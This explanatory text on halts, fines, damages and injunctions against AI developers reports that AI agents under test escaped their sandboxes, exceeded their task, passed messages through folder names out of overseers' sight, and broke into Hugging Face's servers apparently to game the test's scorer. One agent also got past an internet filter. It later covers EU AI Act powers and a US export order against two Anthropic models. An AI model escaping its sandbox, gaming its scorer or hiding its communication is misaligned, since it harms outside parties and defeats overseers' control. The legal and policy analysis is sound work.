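# Regulatory Restrictions on AI Developers and Liability for Harm

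## How the law can act on an AI developer before and after harm

Public authorities and courts can respond in two broad ways when a company's AI system endangers or injures people. An authority can restrict what the company does from then on, for example by ordering it to suspend the training of a model or take one offline. A court can also hold the company liable, so that it has to compensate those it has injured or, if it has committed an offence, face punishment. Much of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An accident at one of them in July 2026 provides a concrete example for explaining these measures.

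### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a computer's command line, to carry out a task over many steps.) Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI ran the test in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes and left out the safeguards that restrain its public models to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

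Agents in the sandboxes could fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internet-connected package store that OpenAI hosted internally. From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to get online. They also used it to send each other messages in the names of folders they created. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them this way. The next day, agents uploaded a specially built dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets while processing it, then used another flaw to run their own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

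OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

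Hugging Face's investigators thought the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents faced tasks with no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to reconstruct the "flags", the pieces of data that serve as proof of success, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not built that check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents joined the attack even though they had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task, while others declined.

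Hugging Face was affected most. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and to credentials for its services. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and notified law enforcement. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content that the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used an account at a company that OpenAI does not name to store credentials and attack files. They gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well.

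Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

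Earlier, in late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals.

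After the discovery, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked the test. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models at issue, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI presented these steps as its own decisions, with its own conditions for restarting. An order from a public authority would differ because the company could not lift it alone.

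Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises, but their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not check OpenAI's own report, which may also be incomplete. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that the agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from 13 May, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He and others who reviewed the evidence saw no sign of a breach at that date. A lawsuit could reveal more, since courts can generally compel a company to produce documents and its staff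 to testify.

### Five measures, and the vocabulary they need

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences for such an event, but that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer. This is partly because "consequences" can mean very different things. Schneier asked why nobody was bringing criminal charges against OpenAI. California's attorney general sued the company in November 2026 for an injunction and civil penalties, among other orders (*California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, IBTimes UK). These requests involve different institutions and require different evidence.

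A *statute* is a written law passed by a legislature. A *regulator* is a public body that supervises an activity, such as aviation or banking, using powers granted and limited by statute. It can open an inquiry on its own initiative, whereas a *court* normally decides only disputes that others bring to it. A *tort* is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured party can sue. In English-speaking countries, much of tort law comes from past judicial decisions rather than statutes, so a person can have a claim over an AI system even if no legislature has written a rule about AI.

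The five measures are then as follows.

- A **halt** is an order of a public authority that suspends training, release or operation for a time or until the developer meets certain conditions. It is one kind of restriction, the general name for binding orders and rules that limit what a developer may do from now on; the US export-control order that took two models of the developer Anthropic offline in June 2026 was also a restriction.
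- An **administrative fine** is a money penalty for breaking a rule, outside the criminal process. US statutes call it a civil penalty.
- **Damages** are the money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the party it has injured. The duty to pay is civil liability, and it usually rests on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone to whom the wrongdoer owed care. Under strict liability the injured party need not prove carelessness.
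- A **conviction** is a criminal court's finding that a person or a company has committed an offence, and it exposes the offender to punishment.
- An **injunction** is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Its effect can be the same as that of a halt, but a judge grants it at the request of a party to a lawsuit; several organisations have filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* against five AI developers.

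The *standard of proof*, which is how certain the decision-maker must be, also varies. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that the alleged facts are more likely than not to be true, while in a criminal case the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a court thinks it about 70% likely that a company's engineer switched off a safety control. If both the claimant and the prosecutor need to prove that fact, only the claimant has succeeded, so the same evidence can lead to an award of damages in a civil case and an acquittal in a criminal one.

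A halt fits this scheme badly. The authority that orders one is often predicting danger, and the statute behind the order determines how serious the danger must be and how much evidence the authority needs. If the developer challenges the order, the judge will typically ask whether the authority stayed within its powers and had adequate grounds, rather than decide the whole matter afresh.

| Measure | Who starts it | What triggers it | What they must prove | Who decides | What follows |
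|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | A regulator or another public authority | Usually risk; sometimes rule-breaking or an accident | That the conditions in the statute exist, such as a serious danger; completed harm is often unnecessary | The authority, and a court if the developer challenges the order | The activity stops until the order expires or the authority lifts it |
| Administrative fine | A regulator or, in many US cases, an attorney general | Rule-breaking | Breach of a particular rule, usually as more likely than not; often no victim is necessary | The regulator, with a right of appeal to a court, or a court from the outset | The developer pays the state |
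| Damages | The injured person or company | Harm | Injury, causation and negligence, or the conditions of strict liability; more likely than not | A judge or jury | The developer pays the injured party |
| Conviction | Usually a public prosecutor | Rule-breaking that amounts to an offence, with or without harm | The forbidden act and, for most serious offences, a guilty state of mind such as intent; beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal court, often with a jury | A fine, or prison for individuals; sometimes an order to compensate victims |
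| Injunction | An injured or threatened party, a public official, or an organisation with a right to sue | Harm or rule-breaking, actual or threatened | A legal wrong and, in many cases, that money would not be an adequate remedy; facts as more likely than not | A judge | The developer must act or stop; disobedience can bring further penalties |

The table is simplified, and legal systems differ most in how they impose fines. The European Commission can fine a company by its own decision, subject to review by the EU's courts, whereas a US state attorney general generally has to sue and ask a court to impose a civil penalty. Fines go to the state, so they don't pay for the victim's repairs. Damages do, but in principle the developer can pay them and continue as before.

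### Why "before" and "after" is only a first approximation

Writers on regulation commonly sort such measures by time. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) distinguish interventions that aim to prevent harm (*ex ante*) from those that respond to it (*ex post*). They class licensing and compulsory pre-release testing as mainly preventive, and incident reporting as mainly responsive. On this scheme, a halt seems to be preventive. Curl and Rozenshtein note that tort liability has elements of both, because damages compensate people who have already suffered harm, and the threat of having to pay gives companies a reason to prevent harm now.

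Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year that its agents will break into somebody's systems, and would owe $50 million in damages if they did. Better isolation of its test machines would cost $1 million a year and reduce the chance to 1%. Expected damages would fall from $2.5 million to $500,000 a year, so a company that only wanted to save money would buy the isolation before any accident and without an order from a regulator. This calculation depends on the company expecting that victims will identify it, sue and win, and that it will actually have to pay. Identifying the company responsible can be hard when the harm is done by an autonomous agent. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know which model had driven it, although its investigation did turn up the name of an OpenAI server.

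A halt can come after an accident, and often will, because an accident is evidence of danger. Before July 2026, an official who wanted to stop OpenAI's tests would have had to rely on predictions about what the agents might do, but after 21 July the official could have cited what they had done. An order issued on 21 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face and would not have repaired its systems. It would still have been preventive, because its purpose would have been to stop another break-in.

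Fines, prosecutions and injunctions can also come before or after harm. A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a compulsory test even if the model later proves harmless, and a prosecutor can charge some offences, including many attempts, where nobody was hurt. Both measures follow rule-breaking, which may happen well before any harm. A court may grant an injunction because of past harm or the threat of it alone, but the order governs what the developer does next.

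## Regulatory restrictions: what they are and what authorises them

A restriction binds a developer from the time it takes effect, and a company that ignores it breaks the law. The authority imposing it needs a legal basis, meaning a statute or other rule of law that gives it the power to do so. Most disputes are about whether that legal basis covers the restriction and whether the facts justify it.

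### The forms a restriction can take

| Form | What it does | Does it need a licensing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of approval | The authority turns down a request for a permission that the developer needs before it trains or releases a model | Yes |
| Conditions | The authority lets the activity go ahead only on stated terms, such as outside testing | No; they can come with a licence or in a separate order |
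| Halt | Suspends training, release or operation for a time or until the developer meets certain conditions | No |
| Licence revocation | Takes away a permission without which the activity is unlawful | Yes |
| Deployment ban | Forbids offering a model to users, in general or to some groups | No |
| Withdrawal | Stops the further supply of a product that is already in the supply chain | No |
| Recall | Takes the product back from customers who already have it, or disables it | No |

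Refusing or revoking permission restricts a developer only where the law forbids the activity without it. Suppose a country required developers to hold a licence before releasing a model with strong hacking abilities. Its regulator could turn down an application, attach conditions to a licence or revoke it after an accident. Without such a law, the regulator would need a separate power to order a halt or a ban. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not require developers to get a licence before they train or release a general-purpose model. The United States has no general licensing system for such models either.

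Whether a regulator must approve a model in advance or can only order a halt matters most when the regulator does nothing. In a licensing system, the developer has to wait for approval, so it must show that the model is safe enough. If the regulator can only order a halt, the model stays in use until the regulator has gathered enough evidence against it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a licensing system that would cover training, the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) and customers' access to the model over the internet. It bases this system on US regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. A company needs a permit to build a nuclear reactor and a licence to operate it, and an AI law could similarly require separate approvals for training and release.

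A ban can apply even where no licence is required. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has forbidden anyone to market or use AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban covers a category of systems, so a company can break it without first receiving an order.

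Withdrawal and recall come from product safety law. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, both can amount to switching off access. If the developer has published the weights, a recall may achieve little, because the developer cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

### Voluntary pauses and the White House accord

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose to stop much of the work that a regulator might have wanted to stop, but none of its decisions was a regulatory restriction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in other training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models, according to the Press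 Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

A developer that pauses voluntarily needs no legal basis, knows its own systems and can act within hours. But it also decides what counts as a reason to stop, and OpenAI's staff saw none in the ExploitGym alarm of June 2026. OpenAI could have ended one of its later pauses early without breaking any order. A misleading public statement about a pause might lead to a claim under consumer protection or securities law, but that claim would not oblige the company to stay paused.

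President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that dismissed its auditor would risk criticism and political pressure, but the accord would not give any authority the power to take its models offline.

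Under EU law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk can use talks with the regulator to offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission, the EU's executive, can then make those commitments binding by decision. A pause offered in this way could become a restriction that the developer could no longer end alone.

### The argument for restricting without proof of harm

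A halt can cost a company a great deal before anyone has shown that its model would have hurt anybody. The argument for allowing it nevertheless has three premises:

1. The activity carries a risk of very serious harm.
2. By the time anyone can prove the harm, it may be impossible to undo.
3. The authority can judge the risk well enough to decide what to stop.

Anyone who accepts all three has a reason to let the authority act on a prediction if the halt is likely to prevent more harm than it causes.

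Evidence of serious risk comes partly from models' past behaviour, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A sceptic can answer that the agents reached little customer content there, and that a small accident reveals little about the probability of a large one. Whether a halt to testing is worthwhile can depend on that probability. Suppose six more months of testing carry a 1% chance of an accident that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a halt that costs the developer and its customers $300 million looks worthwhile. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 million and the same halt does more harm than good. Frontier models are too new and change too quickly for anyone to tell reliably from accident statistics whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%.

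Mark and Scher defend the second premise with examples of governments that acted only after a disaster. The United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that such a reaction could come too late if an AI system surpassed human intelligence and was *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. Publishing dangerous weights is a less speculative example of an irreversible step.

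But many harms from AI can be repaired, as Hugging Face's recovery from the break-in suggests. A halt can also do lasting damage, for example if a small developer runs out of money or a useful medicine is delayed by a year. Developers in countries without the restriction may continue the same work, and the halt would then delay the danger less than its supporters hope.

The third premise looks the weakest at present. When the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were about to start, the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes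 did not know what their agents were doing. An authority with so little information could halt a harmless model and leave a dangerous one running.

One reply is that authorities can learn. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' information, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. Another reply is that developers can be made to produce the evidence. Under Mark and Scher's licensing system, a developer would have to find out whether a model is safe before releasing it. The regulator would then have less to discover for itself, though its staff would still have to be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one.

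### What an authority must show: *Hornbeck v. Salazar*

An authority can lawfully order a halt only if a statute gives it the power to do so, however good the argument for it. In the United States, the *major questions doctrine* requires Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude from this that a federal agency would need a new statute before it could license frontier models. Officials without such a statute may use an older law written for another purpose, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

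The authority must then make findings, which are conclusions about the facts that satisfy the conditions in the statute. A dispute about oil drilling shows what can go wrong. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. On 28 May the US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf, covering both new wells and wells that already had permits. According to *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster* (Schiff, 2010), his department could suspend drilling that created an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm. The companies that serviced the rigs argued that the moratorium went beyond this power.

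In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (Feldman, 2010), a federal judge blocked the moratorium on 22 June with a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court can decide the whole case. He found that the government's action was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this test, a US court asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a reasoned explanation connecting them to its decision. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Deepwater Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2010), the government had not shown how its evidence supported stopping all deepwater drilling for six months, and the judge called the measure "blanket, generic, [and] indeed punitive".

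He also asked whether all aeroplanes were dangerous because one was. David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, used the same comparison to defend the moratorium. He argued in the group's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that the government could reasonably ground the fleet after a 747 crashed until it knew the cause. Guest's example is persuasive because aircraft of one type share a design, so a fault in one may well exist in the others. Salazar needed to explain why the other rigs were likely to have the same problem as the Deepwater Horizon.

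A regulator that halted cyber tests at every frontier developer because of the Hugging Face break-in would also have to show that other developers' test environments had similar weaknesses. Anthropic's reports of comparable incidents in its own tests would help justify halting Anthropic's tests, but would prove little about a company that isolated its machines properly. An order against OpenAI alone would be easier to justify.

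*Hornbeck* has limited weight as a precedent because no appeals court endorsed its reasoning. ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010) records that the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, refused in July 2010 to reinstate the moratorium while the case continued. Salazar replaced the moratorium with a new one on 12 July. The Fifth Circuit then declined to decide whether the injunction had been right, because the original moratorium no longer existed. In February 2011, Feldman held the department in contempt over the replacement, but the Fifth Circuit later reversed that ruling. An agency whose reasons fail in court may therefore be able to try again with better ones.

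### Hearings, emergencies and review

Before an authority takes something valuable from a developer, it normally has to tell the developer what it plans and why, and let the developer respond. In the United States, this follows from the constitutional guarantee of due process. Courts generally demand more of an authority when it revokes an existing licence than when it refuses a new one, because the licence holder has more to lose. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define a developer's entitlement to develop a model and specify when it begins.

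In an emergency, the authority can issue the order first, with a hearing soon afterwards. If agents are attacking another company's servers, ten days' notice would defeat the purpose of the order. The authority must be able to explain why it could not wait, and the case for acting without a hearing weakens once the immediate danger has passed.

The measure should also go no further than the danger requires. EU law calls this *proportionality*. The measure must be suitable and necessary, and its burden must not be excessive relative to its aim. If cutting a developer's test machines off from the internet would prevent another break-in, the authority would struggle to justify a ban on selling the model to the public. US administrative law has no general test under that name, but a judge can ask why the agency ignored a narrower option.

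Finally, a developer can ask a court to review the order. An appeal does not usually suspend the order automatically, so the developer also has to ask for temporary relief. For a short halt, this request can matter more than the final judgment, because a six-month order may expire before a full trial and a later win would not recover the lost time.

### Free speech and licences for models in the United States

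The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, is a further obstacle to licensing. US courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, measures that stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. A developer could argue that a model, or part of it, is speech and that requiring a licence to release it is therefore a prior restraint.

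Mark and Scher begin with *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required its author, Daniel Bernstein, to get a licence before he could publish it. A district court accepted that his source code, the text that programmers write and read, was protected speech. On Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only tells a machine what to do. They put model weights in the same category, since engineers don't use trillions of individual numbers to convey ideas to each other. The First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them.

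*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the analogy is open to challenge. Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics may say function and expression are inseparable in a language model, because its function is to produce language. They also think the text people generate with a model is probably protected as the user's own speech, which gives a developer another way to challenge restrictions on access.

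Even if a model counts as speech, they expect courts to uphold a licensing system as an *administrative prior restraint*, a permit procedure with legal safeguards. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor bears the burden of proof. For AI, the last requirement would remove a main advantage of licensing, because the government would again have to prove that the model was dangerous. Later decisions have relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on what someone wants to say. A licence based on a model's ability to break into computers would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one based on the opinions in its output.

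Secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher classify them as classic prior restraints, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Their generally favourable assessment of licensing deserves some caution, because Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, and because no court has yet ruled on a licensing system for frontier models.

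Curl and Rozenshtein cite federal rulings that blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds, because the laws were so broad that they could deter parody and satire. Those laws restricted particular content, which makes them more vulnerable to free-speech challenges than a rule about an AI model's hacking ability.

US states have so far preferred disclosure to licensing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. The act gives no agency the power to order a model offline. New York's legislature went further in June 2025 and passed a bill that forbade developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments have since removed that ban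 from the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The Italian order against ChatGPT

European authorities had stopped an AI product before the AI Act existed. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets authorities limit or ban such processing. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages.

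The order targeted data processing, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing data, so it blocked Italian users. In April the Garante told OpenAI what it had to change, including giving users better information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the original order.

The Garante announced a fine of €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The halt had ended almost three years earlier, so the judgment could not undo OpenAI's weeks out of the Italian market or the changes it had made to get the service restored. The Garante's power also covered only personal data, so it could not have used the same law to stop ChatGPT simply because the model was good at hacking.

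### The EU AI Act: evaluate, then restrict

The AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models whether or not they involve personal data. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for developers of these models since 2 August 2026. It usually starts by requesting information. If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Such a risk arises from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*.

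The European Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the hosting infrastructure and as much access as the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot track what the evaluators do.

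Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to comply with certain duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with such a request. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition of its own. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, describes these measures as ways to enforce the developer's obligations, according to Springlex (2024). A developer could therefore argue that the Commission must identify a breach before it takes a model off the market. The Commission could reply that the article itself requires only that the measure be necessary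 and appropriate.

The same recital gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. That law gives them at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure, except in urgent cases. Before the Commission imposes a fine, developers have at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file.

The implementing regulation adds a power for the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can use this power if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it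 settle the details of evaluations and fine proceedings, so a developer could challenge an interim ban on the ground that procedural rules cannot create a new power to ban a model.

National authorities have a separate power over AI *systems*, the products built with models. Under *Article 79* of the EU's AI Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to believe a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or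 within 30 days if the case involves a practice the Act prohibits.

Two things limit what Article 79 can do about frontier developers for now. First, the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so an authority cannot yet find that a system breaches them. Second, some systems, including ChatGPT, use a model made by the same provider. The AI Office, not the national authority, supervises these systems, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

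### The first months of enforcement

By early December 2026, the only steps the Commission was reported to have taken were requests for information. It sent the first in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

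On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations remained possible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go further if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

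The Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers contest its reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of models that escape from a test environment. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exemption applies to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, but the argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved.

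Article 93 creates a similar problem for anyone who wants to stop training. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the supply of a model to others, so the Commission cannot withdraw a model that nobody outside the company can use. It might try to limit internal work by requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, but it would first need an evaluation and would have to show that the Act applies before a model is released.

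## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department got two Anthropic models taken offline worldwide with only a letter, although the United States had no licensing system for frontier models. The department relied on export control law, which governs what companies may send abroad.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

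Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

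US citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Asking users for a passport might not have been enough, because business customers build models into their own software. A US firm's foreign employees can reach a model through such software without logging in to Anthropic's site, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out.

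Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations on a government list to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day, Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

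Anthropic made commitments in return. Lutnick said it would look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models, prompt information about serious weaknesses in its safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry. It also trained a new filter to block the behaviour that had worried the government, and acknowledged that the filter would reject harmless programming requests more often.

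These promises have more force than a voluntary pause because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane objects that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, but its objection rests on the wording of Lutnick's letter.

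### How the letter worked

The order rested on a chain of legal powers:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
2. Exporters usually consult published rules to find out whether they need a licence. BIS can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that a particular kind of export now needs one. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule.
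3. From then on, the company breaks the law if it goes ahead without a licence. Anthropic could apply for one through BIS's ordinary online system, and the requirement would last until BIS changed it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

Lutnick's order formally created a licensing system for two models from one company, but in effect it halted them. BIS had sent such letters before, mostly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

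Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers "military-intelligence end uses", meaning use by or for the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a user. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

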